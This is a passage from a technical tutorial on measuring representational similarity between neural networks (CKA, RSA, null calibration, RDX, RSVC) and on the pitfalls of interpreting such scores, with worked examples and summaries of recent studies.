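Ignoring ties, a delta of 0.762 means that a same-slide pair was closer than a different-slide pair 88% of the time. For disease, the range from 0.120 to 0.210 corresponds to 56% to 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Some dependence on the slide is legitimate, since patches from one slide show the same patient's tissue. But slides also differ in staining and scanning, and a classifier built on the embeddings could use those differences as a shortcut.

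To separate the two, Mishra and Lotter adjusted the colours of all patches to match a common stain. Slide dependence fell by between 5.5% (CONCH) and 20.5% (PLIP), so staining accounts for part of it. Disease dependence fell less in absolute terms, but by a larger proportion in all six models. For PLIP, it fell by 39%, from 0.152 to 0.093. Either the adjustment removed real information about tissue or some of the apparent disease signal had come from the stain, so it would be risky to assume that stain adjustment is harmless.

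The embeddings could contain information about disease even if the distances between them depend on it only weakly. A distance adds up differences across the whole embedding, so a few directions could separate the cancers well while contributing little to the total.

Mishra and Lotter also suggest that Prov-GigaPath may agree with the other models because all of them depend on the slide, and Prov-GigaPath depends on it most. Grouping patches by slide can directly explain little of this agreement, because only 0.5% of the distances in a batch are between patches from the same slide. For the explanation to hold, the models would have to agree on which slides resemble each other. Running RSA on each slide's average embedding would test this, and running it within single slides would show how much agreement remains without differences between slides.

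### Finding the images behind a difference

An RSA score of 0.42 doesn't reveal what two models disagree about. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, developed a method called RDX that finds groups of images that one model holds together and the other does not:

1. For each image, rank all the others by distance in model A, and again in model B. Ranks make the two models comparable without a shared scale.
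2. For each pair, subtract the rank in B from the rank in A and divide by the smaller of the two. A change from rank 1 to rank 101 then counts far more than a change from 500 to 600. A squashing function limits the largest values.
3. Convert the results into a table in which a high value means "close in A but not in B", and use a standard clustering method to find groups of images with high values.
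4. From each group, show the image and neighbours with the strongest disagreement, as a grid of 9 to 25 images.

Swapping A and B gives the groups that only model B holds together.

The team first tested RDX on cases where they knew the answer. They trained one network to give upside-down digits the same labels as upright ones, and another to give them separate labels. As expected, the grids for the first network mixed upright and upside-down 6s, 7s and 9s, while those for the second showed clean groups such as upside-down 5s. In another test, they represented each bird photograph as a vector of 112 scores for features such as wing pattern, then deleted the score for spotted wings. RDX produced a grid mixing spotted and unspotted wings for the reduced vectors and a grid of only spotted wings for the full ones. A method that looks for concepts in each model separately produced nearly identical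 grids, unrelated to spots.

They then compared DINO with DINOv2 on photographs of primates. They first fitted a linear map to maximise the two models' CKA, so that stretching alone could not explain any remaining difference. DINOv2 separated tan gibbons from gibbons with white fur on the chin, whereas DINO mixed them together.

RDX also outperformed the alternatives on a numerical score, the share of image pairs in a grid that are closer in one model than in the other. This is weaker evidence than the tests with deliberate changes, because RDX selects images for that property. Kondapaneni and colleagues advise against optimising the score and recommend looking at the grids as well.

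RDX returns groups for any two models, even if they differ only by chance. Running it on two training runs of one encoder would show what chance groups look like. RDX also needs a table of all image pairs, and its developers had tried it on at most about 5,000 images. In a comparison of maple species, only some of the differences it found matched differences in classification, so a striking image grid may have no practical consequence.

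The same three researchers introduced another method, RSVC, in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025). RSVC cuts the images that a model assigns to one class into patches and breaks the model's activations down into ten recurring patterns, or concepts. Each patch then has a strength for each concept. A sparse linear model predicts those strengths from a second network's activations, and the correlation between predicted and actual strengths shows how well the second network represents the concept. Unlike CKA, RSVC gives a feature a full score even if the second network represents it only weakly, as long as a linear model can recover it.

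A controlled test of RSVC compared two networks trained on bird photographs, some of which had a small pink square added. In the first network's training images, the square appeared only on common eiders, in 70% of their photographs, so it helped to identify that species. In the second's, it appeared in half the photographs of every species, so it was useless for identification. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network that had a similarity of about zero to the second, while two other concepts matched well. Both networks had about 34% accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

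A second test checked whether poorly matched concepts affect the classifier's decisions. The team replaced a concept's actual strengths with those predicted from the other network and passed the result to the classifier. Worse predictions changed the classifier's output more, but only for concepts that mattered to its decisions. In one comparison on ImageNet, a convolutional network had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The closest match the linear model could build from a vision transformer responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people.

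RSVC needs predicted classes to group the images, and its replacement test needs a classifier. The RSVC paper fine-tuned DINO and a masked autoencoder on labelled bird photographs before comparing them. An auditor could use clusters of embeddings instead of classes, but would first have to check that the clusters suit both models. RDX works directly on encoders, so it is easier to start with when no labels exist. If the auditor later has a classifier built on the encoder, the replacement test can show whether a difference between the models changes any decisions.

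## Correcting similarity scores for chance, width, layer search and input structure

When embeddings are wide and inputs are few, two encoders can have a high CKA even if their embeddings are unrelated. Searching many layers for the best match raises scores further, as do inputs that even untrained networks would arrange similarly. To interpret a score, an auditor needs to know how much of it these effects could produce on their own.

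### What unrelated embeddings score

Suppose two encoders each turn $n$ inputs into embeddings of $d$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. In both Gram matrices, the diagonal entries are about $d$, while the off-diagonal entries have mean 0 and variance $d$.

In CKA's numerator, the off-diagonal products are positive as often as negative, so they nearly cancel. The $n$ diagonal products are each about $d^2$ and do not cancel. In the denominator, the squared entries of either matrix add up to about $nd^2$ on the diagonal and $n^2d$ off it. This gives

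$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d} .$$

With 1,000 inputs, the chance level is 0.09 for 100 dimensions, 0.5 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.80 for DINOv3's 4,096. Lowering it to 0.05 at DINOv3's width requires about 78,000 images.

If two encoders differ in width, Murphy and colleagues' formula gives approximately the geometric mean of their two chance levels. On 1,000 images, a small DINO model of width 384 has a chance level of 0.28 with another encoder of the same width, but 0.47 with one as wide as DINOv3. Someone looking for the encoder most similar to the small DINO model could therefore pick the wider candidate only because its chance level is higher.

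Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, which usually lowers the chance level. Shi and colleagues, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all ways of shuffling one model's inputs:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \bar K_{ii}\big)^2}{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2} .$$

The participation ratio (PR) measures an embedding's effective number of dimensions. It equals 1 when all the variance lies in one direction and rises as the variance spreads out. Two embeddings that each have 4,096 dimensions but a PR of 50 have a chance-level similarity score of only 0.05 on 1,000 inputs.

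The three-input example from the previous section is small enough to show the same effect by hand. Model A places P, Q and R at −1, 0 and 1, and model B places two of them at −1 and the third, an outlier, at 2. Shuffling model B's embeddings among the inputs is equally likely to make P, Q or R the outlier.

| Input paired with the outlier | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0 | −1 |
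| R (the true pairing) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0** |

The CKA of 0.75 is therefore unremarkable, since two out of three random pairings produce it. The formula also gives an average of 0.5 for two one-dimensional embeddings and three inputs. RSA averages zero for any number of inputs, because it compares only distances between different inputs and shuffling gives every pair the same expected distance.

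The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. After shuffling, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one model has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being among its $k$ neighbours in the other, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, the expected overlap is about 0.01.

### Debiased CKA

The inflation in CKA comes from the diagonal, so one remedy is to remove it. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero and then centres each matrix $K$ with a modified formula. For $i \neq j$,

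$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} K_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} K_{lj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{l,m} K_{lm} ,$$

and the diagonal stays at zero. The divisors allow for the missing diagonal, so that every row still adds up to zero. The score is the cosine similarity between the two resulting matrices, as before.

Shi and colleagues show that this score averages exactly zero over all shufflings, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$. That is about 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs, so even a debiased CKA of 0.02 would be well above chance. Unlike ordinary linear CKA, the score can be slightly negative.

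Murphy and colleagues showed how much debiasing matters by comparing the layers of two image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 images. Ordinary CKA was high even when they replaced the scans with random numbers. With real scans, it was only slightly higher when they matched the scans to the correct images than when they shuffled the pairs. Debiased CKA was about zero for both random numbers and shuffled scans, and slightly positive for correctly matched scans in early visual areas. When they used magnetoencephalography instead, ordinary CKA was again well above zero, but debiased CKA showed no agreement.

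### Searching many layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers. The highest of many noisy scores is usually well above their average. For independent scores with normally distributed noise, the expected maximum is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average for ten scores and 3.2 for a thousand. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, so this gap is smaller in practice.

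With debiased CKA and 1,000 inputs, noise would typically raise the best score among a thousand unrelated pairs to only about 0.01 or less. Searching across layers is a larger problem with ordinary CKA, because it favours layers whose effective dimension gives them a high chance level.

### Null calibration step by step

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, developed a correction for both problems that works with any similarity measure:

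1. Compute the summary to be reported, such as one CKA score or the maximum over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order for all its layers, so that each embedding in the other model has a random partner.
3. Recompute the same summary, including the search for the best layers. Repeat this with new shuffles, 200 times in their synthetic tests.
4. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
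5. Rescale the real score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 gives a calibrated score of $0.05/0.20=0.25$. A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.09 gives 0.56, which is higher even though the raw score is lower.

In tests with independent random data, at most about 5% of calibrated scores were above zero, as intended. The order of the steps matters, because when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, the result still rose with the number of layers.

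The guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, but in medical data they often aren't. In the pathology comparison by Mishra and Lotter, each slide supplied 50 patches. Shuffling all the patches would destroy the grouping by slide, so two models that were similar only in how they group patches by slide would score above chance. Shuffling patches only within each slide would preserve that similarity in the shuffled scores, so a score above chance would show that the models also distinguish patches within a slide in similar ways.

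### Do models become more alike as they grow?

The correction has changed the evidence in a prominent debate over whether models converge towards a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposed this convergence in 2024.

Gröger and colleagues tested this with 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. For each pair, they took the highest score over all layers. They then measured how strongly the scores correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

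| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Similarity after the best rotation (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They concluded that different models increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but found little evidence that the overall layouts are converging. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. After calibration, a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs showed no alignment, so the similarity did not extend to the distances between neighbours.

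The remaining correlation of 0.45 isn't zero. The comparison included only 12 language models, too few to distinguish a weak trend from none.

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that calrating the maximum similarity score over layers can itself remove a trend. They used the same captioned images and 17 vision models, but compared language models of different sizes within single families. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model.

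| Family | Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

They explain that the threshold is set by the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest score. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.30 and the highest chance level among its layer pairs is 0.10, so its calibrated score is about 0.22. A larger model's best score is 0.40, but another of its layer pairs has a chance level of 0.30, so its calibrated score is about 0.14. If the larger model's best-scoring pair has a chance level of 0.10, calibrating at that pair would give about 0.33, and the score would still rise with model size.

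The measurements fit this account. Shi and colleagues predicted the thresholds for three of the families from the effective dimensions of each model's layers. The trend disappeared or reversed where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling in size and the threshold by only 0.0063, so the trend remained. When they fixed the layer in advance at the middle or end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families.

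The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each. Three models have six possible orders, so even a perfect trend has a one in six probability of arising by chance. The fixed-layer result depends on the preprocessing, which clips extreme values before scaling each embedding to length 1. Without clipping, the trend at the middle layer of BLOOMZ reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, the measure whose trend had remained after calibration.

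Gröger and colleagues showed that raw CKA cannot support a claim of convergence when the models differ in width and depth. The calibrated maximum is a sound test of whether two models have anything in common, but Shi and colleagues showed that it cannot rule out convergence. It also ranks models poorly, because one high-dimensional layer can lower a model's score. Researchers have not yet settled whether the overall layout converges.

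Sample size also affects neighbour overlap. *Back into Plato's Cave* had reported that overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger samples. In Shi and colleagues' measurements with ten neighbours, the median overlap fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. But the overlap expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about twice the chance level to 14 times. With more images, the ten nearest ones are also closer to the input, so the measure tests finer distinctions. Results with 10 and 100 neighbours agreed to within 4% when the neighbours made up the same share of the sample ($k/n$). An auditor comparing samples of different sizes should keep this share fixed.

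Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer another reason why similarity may rise with width. They model an embedding as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, such as "bridge" or "tourist attraction". A wider embedding has room for these directions to be closer to perpendicular, so they interfere less and different models can agree better. Their theory also explains why models might agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall layout. Inputs that share many attributes are close in every model, but each model weights the attributes differently.

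Bangachev and colleagues found that, in 30 encoders, the attribute directions they extracted were closer to perpendicular in wider embeddings, while the raw embeddings were not. They say this refutes the explanation based on chance. The result suggests that effective dimension may not rise with width in these encoders. But a component shared by all inputs can also keep raw embeddings from being perpendicular, and CKA removes that component by centring. Shuffling the inputs measures the chance level directly. Chance similarity and real agreement from greater width can both be present, and calibration does not penalise the real agreement.

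### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Shuffling destroys every relation between the two models, including relations that any network would preserve. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels will usually have similar embeddings in the early layers of any network, trained or not, so two untrained networks can easily pass null calibration.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, using the first layer of an image classifier and 20 small photographs. They compared two random networks, each made by adding different large noise to the weights of a trained network. They also compared the trained network with a copy fine-tuned on similar photographs.

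| Pair | CKA | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Trained network and fine-tuned copy | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The correction starts from the Gram matrix of the raw pixels, $K^0$. For each network, it finds the multiple of $K^0$ that best fits the network's own Gram matrix $K$ and subtracts it:

$$K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(K^0_{ij})^2} .$$

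It then adjusts the remainders to make them valid Gram matrices and computes CKA between them. The random networks still scored 0.43, so zero isn't the right reference point even after correction.

A larger test paired an ImageNet classifier with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and checked whether each pair was more similar than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA detected this similarity in all 50 pairs. Ordinary CKA detected it in 0% or 28% of pairs, depending on how Cui and colleagues had made the random networks. From the fifth block on, neither version detected it in more than 4%. The correction assumes that pixel similarity adds linearly to the network's own similarities, which is less plausible in deep layers, so it is of limited use for the final embedding that most auditors examine.

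Alternatively, one can compute the score for untrained networks with the same architecture on the same inputs, which works at any depth. Whether to subtract the inputs' contribution depends on the question. A hospital replacing its encoder wants to know whether the new one groups X-rays the same way as the old one, so agreement based on overall brightness counts. A researcher asking whether two training methods teach the same things should exclude agreement that existed before training.

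### A different dataset can change the ranking

The choice of inputs affects how similar two models appear. For example, Bangachev and colleagues found that the neighbours of common words match more closely across language models and text encoders than those of rare words do.

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how much such effects change comparisons between models. They computed CKA between each pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, and correlated the resulting scores between each pair of datasets. The average correlation was 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124). The scores often changed from one dataset to another, but the order of the model pairs was largely stable.

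The training objective had the most effect on how consistent similarities were across datasets, while architecture had little. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most consistent, and those between supervised and image–text models were the least. The effect of the objective is hard to separate from that of the training data, because only image–text models were trained on the largest datasets, and none of them were trained on ImageNet alone. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training on categories or captions ties a representation to particular concepts, which makes it behave less predictably on images without those concepts.

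Similarities between encoders measured on medical images and on aircraft photographs were among the least consistent with those measured on other datasets. A ranking of encoders by similarity on everyday photographs therefore poorly predicts their similarity on X-rays.

The link between similarity and performance also varied by dataset. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, models with similar representations had similar accuracy. On ImageNet, the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations.

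### Correcting for noisy observations

Comparisons between vision and language models usually give the language model one caption per image. Another person would have described the same scene differently, and the caption's embedding reflects the wording as well as the scene. Kutlu (2026) separates the two effects in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* by using several captions of each image.

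Let $B$ be the covariance of the part of the embeddings that all captions of a scene share, and $W$ the covariance of the part that differs between captions. If the variations in the two models are unrelated, CKA between the averages of several observations factorises:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}} = \mathrm{CKA}^* \times A_{\text{image}} \times A_{\text{text}}, \qquad A = \frac{\|B\|}{\|B + W/r\|} .$$

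Here $r$ is the number of observations averaged, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. $\mathrm{CKA}^*$ is the similarity between the shared parts. The reliability $A$ is 1 if all captions of a scene get the same embedding. Embedding two captions per scene is enough to estimate $A$.

On 3,200 photographs from COCO, a small sentence encoder called MiniLM had a CKA of 0.517 with a large DINOv2 model, compared with 0.407 for the language model Pythia-6.9B. MiniLM is trained to give similar embeddings to sentences with the same meaning, and its reliability was 0.796, compared with 0.606 for Pythia. The image side has a reliability of 1 because every model sees the same image file. Dividing each CKA by the text model's reliability gives 0.65 for MiniLM and 0.67 for Pythia, so MiniLM's lead came from its lower sensitivity to wording. The correction also reversed the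 order on 5,000 video clips, raising MiniLM's score from 0.268 to 0.516 and Pythia's from 0.171 to 0.546.

Kutlu fixed the tests and their tolerances before running the main experiments. On the video clips, a prediction based on two captions matched the CKA measured with averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions to within 0.004. The corresponding test on COCO failed because the uncertainty was slightly too large. A prediction that the gap between two families of language models would shrink after averaging was wrong for the clips.

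These results are relevant to the dispute about convergence. Raw CKA fell as Pythia models grew, on both COCO and the video clips, mainly because the larger models were less reliable across captions. The corrected score rose slightly on COCO and was nearly flat on the clips. In Shi and colleagues' data, the highest CKA over all layers rose steadily with model size in the same family. The studies used different images, layers and versions of CKA, so even the direction of a trend can depend on these choices.

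The correction fails when reliability is very low. For an early layer of a small Pythia model, it turned a CKA of 0.004 into 0.919, which is meaningless because the layer's representations of different captions of the same scene had almost nothing in common. The raw score is also more suitable for describing a deployed system that receives one caption per image, because sensitivity to wording is part of that system's behaviour.

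Giving two models the same input can raise their similarity score. The median CKA between two language models on COCO was 0.574 when both read the same caption and 0.193 when they read different captions of the same image. Kutlu therefore gives the language models separate captions before comparing their similarity with the similarity between a language model and a vision model.

### What to report beside a score

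Readers can only judge a similarity score if they know how it was obtained and what else could have produced it. For CKA, the debiased version is a sensible default. The following belong beside any score:

- The source and number of inputs, the preprocessing, and the width and effective dimension of both embeddings. For neighbour overlap, $k$ as well.
- The average and the 95% threshold over shuffled pairings, with any grouping of the inputs taken into account.
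- The layers compared and how the auditor chose them. After a search, this means the number of pairs searched, the calibrated maximum and the score at a layer fixed in advance.
- The score for untrained networks with the same architectures and, if possible, for two training runs of one encoder.
- The score on at least one other relevant dataset, such as X-rays from a second hospital.
- The reliability of each side, if there are several observations of each input.
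- A margin of error. The usual bootstrap draws inputs with replacement, and CKA then treats two copies of one image as different images that both models find identical. In Kutlu's tests, this inflated the underlying similarity estimate by up to 180%. Setting the entries between copies to zero reduced the bias to below 2%.

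## What methods from neuroscience can and cannot show about models

RSA was developed to solve a practical problem in neuroscience. Researchers can record neurons in monkeys with electrodes, but in people they often use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Neurons, voxels and the units of a computer model do not correspond one to one. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed connecting brain recordings, behaviour and computational models by comparing tables of distances, which does not require matching the individual parts.

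In an early application, Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini compared people and macaques using inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps to recognise objects. Both species saw the same pictures in random order, and the analysis treated each picture separately so that no grouping chosen in advance could shape the result. The two species' tables matched closely, and in both, animate objects were far from inanimate ones.

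Researchers soon applied the same reasoning to artificial networks. They took a high score between a network and IT cortex, or between two networks, as evidence that the two process images in similar ways.

### What changes when the system is a network

A network is much easier to study than a brain because researchers can record every unit without noise, try any input, and alter any part to see what happens. With fMRI, they first have to estimate the response to each stimulus from noisy data, usually by regression, which network recordings don't require. *Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) showed that this estimation adds spurious structure to the similarity table.

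Some refinements of RSA are less justified when there is no noise. Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, developed a version that sets very small distances to zero and treats all very large ones as equal. This discards little information about a noisy brain, which cannot reliably distinguish two stimuli whose responses differ by less than the noise. In a network without noise, a later classifier may depend on such a small difference.

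The most important advantage is the ability to intervene. If RSA suggests that two encoders both respond to shape, an auditor can change the shapes in the images, or shift the embeddings along the direction that tracks shape, and measure the effect on a classifier. The auditor therefore doesn't have to rely on correlation alone. But inferences from perfect recordings can still be wrong, and all the problems below also occur in networks without noise.

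### From similar geometry to similar computation

The argument that similar geometry means similar computation depends on several assumptions:

- The score describes how the two systems arrange inputs in general, and would be about the same with other stimuli.
- Two systems that arrange inputs alike respond to the same features of those inputs.
- The features that account for most of the distance between embeddings are the ones that matter most to the system.
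- Two systems that compute the same thing arrange inputs alike. Without this, a low score is no evidence of a difference.

Each of them can fail, though some of the failures are easier to produce in an experiment than to find in practice.

### Different features, same distances

Suppose one system sorts objects by shininess and another by shape. Balloons and light bulbs are both shiny and round, while dogs are neither. On pictures of all three, the two systems will produce similar tables of distances even though they respond to different properties. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a mimic effect.

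They produced it in networks by adding one coloured pixel to every CIFAR-10 image, at a location that indicated the class. A network trained on these images learned to use only the pixel. It classified images perfectly with the pixel and scored close to chance without it. A second network, trained on the original images, ignored the pixel.

The team chose the ten pixel locations so that classes far apart in the normal network also had pixels far apart in the image. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the distances between pixels did not follow the normal network's geometry. It was also low on images without the pixel, whichever locations the team had used in training. The same two networks can therefore have a high RSA score on one set of images and a low score on another.

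A similar experiment used recordings from macaque IT cortex. Networks that relied on a small patch in each image matched the recordings as closely as networks trained normally on ImageNet and then on the unmodified images.

Dujmović and colleagues had planted these cues using the target geometry, so they also tested placing the pixels by category alone. They put pixels for inanimate objects near the top of the image and pixels for animate ones near the bottom, with humans on the left and other animals on the right. The scores were still misleadingly high. Real categories often have this kind of nested structure. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a system that uses only one of these properties may have much the same layout as a system that uses another. That makes accidental mimicry plausible, but it doesn't show how much of any published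 score comes from it.

Two encoders can get a high similarity score even when they use different features of the images. An auditor can test for this by changing the images. For example, if one encoder groups chest X-rays by disease and another groups them by printed text that tends to appear with the disease, covering the text should lower the similarity score between the encoders.

### Features that take up more of the embedding

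RSA on Euclidean distances and CKA both give more weight to features that vary more. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether this variance reflects a feature's importance to the network. They trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs to give two yes-or-no answers, each with its own output. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly.

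*Representation biases*, a later paper by an overlapping team (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the outputs, and the hard feature for only about 5%. A plot of the two leading principal components showed two clean clusters for the easy feature and no trace of the hard one. Someone looking at that plot would conclude that the network's computation is much simpler than it is.

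A small calculation shows what a tenfold difference can do to CKA. Let $e$ and $h$ be the easy and hard features, each equal to 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Model A represents both, with the embedding $(\sqrt{10}\,e,\, h)$. Model B represents only $e$ and model C only $h$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{10}{\sqrt{101}}\approx 0.995, \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(A,C)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{101}}\approx 0.10 .$$

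A linear classifier can read either feature from model A without error, yet A looks almost identical to B and almost unrelated to C.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA in trained networks. Networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled those that computed only the easy one. Some networks trained on the same hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features. Cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results.

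The gap arises partly because the networks learned the easy feature first. Training them on the hard one first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest of the gap arises because networks can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These use different intermediate steps, which spread the feature's variance over different directions in different networks.

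The feature that is easier to learn doesn't always dominate. In residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, shape accounted for more variance than colour in one set of images, although colour was easier to learn. The order changed with other images and outputs, so an auditor cannot correct the bias with a fixed rule about simple features. The experiments also used labelled tasks with known features, so the size of the effect in a large self-supervised encoder is unknown.

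Intervention did reveal the hard feature's role. When the team shifted the embeddings along the hard feature's direction, every hard answer flipped and the easy answers stayed the same. Flipping the hard answers required a smaller shift than flipping the easy ones, because the hard feature took up less variance.

But those researchers knew what to look for, and Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually choose what to alter by running a regression, clustering or principal component analysis, all of which favour high-variance features. An intervention can confirm that the feature they found matters without revealing the ones they missed. A strong intervention can also hide the effect of another feature, making the chosen one look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour thoroughly first. In the example, anyone who knew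 that the network also gave the hard answer would keep looking until they had explained it.

### Same output, different Gram matrix

Even very small networks can perform the same computation with different geometry. Suppose two hidden units represent the inputs P, Q and R as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the output is the first unit minus the second. The outputs are then 1, −1 and 0.

As in the recommender models, we can stretch one axis without changing the outputs by tripling the first unit's activity and dividing its outgoing weight by three. The outputs also stay the same if we instead leave both units unchanged and add a third unit that is active for P and Q and has an outgoing weight of zero.

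| | Original | First unit tripled | Extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0, 2) |
| Q | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 2) |
| R | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Outputs | 1, −1, 0 | 1, −1, 0 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Dot products PQ, PR, QR | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 9, 1 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Distances PQ, PR, QR | 1.41, 1, 1 | 3.16, 1, 3 | 1.41, 2.24, 2.24 |
| CKA with original | 1 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| RSA with original (ranks) | 1 | 0.87 | −1 |

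Adding the extra unit makes P and Q the closest pair instead of the most distant, and RSA falls to its lowest possible value, even though the network gives the same three answers as before.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends in networks with two linear layers. If $W_1$ maps inputs to hidden units and $W_2$ maps hidden units to outputs, any invertible matrix $Q$ gives

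$$W_2W_1 = (W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1),$$

while the hidden Gram matrix changes from $X^\top W_1^\top W_1X$ to $X^\top W_1^\top Q^\top Q\,W_1X$. A rotation leaves it unchanged, as before, but most other choices of $Q$ do not. Extra hidden units allow further changes. Braun and colleagues proved that hidden representations can take almost any form without affecting the output on the training data, and illustrated this by arranging the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant.

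The data completely determine the Gram matrix if training keeps the weights as small as possible, or if it minimises the hidden activity and the outgoing weights together. These two conditions generally give different Gram matrices, so RSA between a network trained under one and a network trained under the other can be below 1 even when both compute the same function.

Braun and colleagues then asked which practical requirements favour the constrained solutions. Resistance to small random errors in the weights does, but good performance on new data and resistance to input noise do not. Weight errors matter because the output error they are expected to cause grows with the sum of squared hidden activities and squared outgoing weights. In the example above, treated as a linear network, this sum is 6 for the original, 14 with the extra unit and about 21 with the tripled one.

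They also tested networks with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs. After training one on handwritten digits, they rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They obtained this arrangement through deliberate optimisation, whereas ordinary training often starts from small weights or penalises large ones, which favours task-related geometry. The proofs therefore show what is possible but provide little evidence of how often it happens.

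*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) showed that a broad class of changes that leave a nonlinear network's function fixed can be reduced to adding, duplicating and rescaling features. The paper separates the network's representational geometry into an essential part and an auxiliary part that can vary without changing the function. The auxiliary part can vary more in networks with more spare capacity.

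A related calculation in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) shows how irrelevant activity lowers CKA. One network represents $P$ inputs in $k$ dimensions. Another contains a rotated copy of the same representation, plus strong random activity in many other dimensions. As the random activity grows, CKA falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$. With ten shared dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this bound is 0.1. Yet a linear map can recover the first network's representation perfectly from the second.

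Symmetry in the stimuli can also change the geometry, even without spare units or rescaling. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers four neurons that respond to directions around a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron responds to half the circle. The four test stimuli are also 90 degrees apart.

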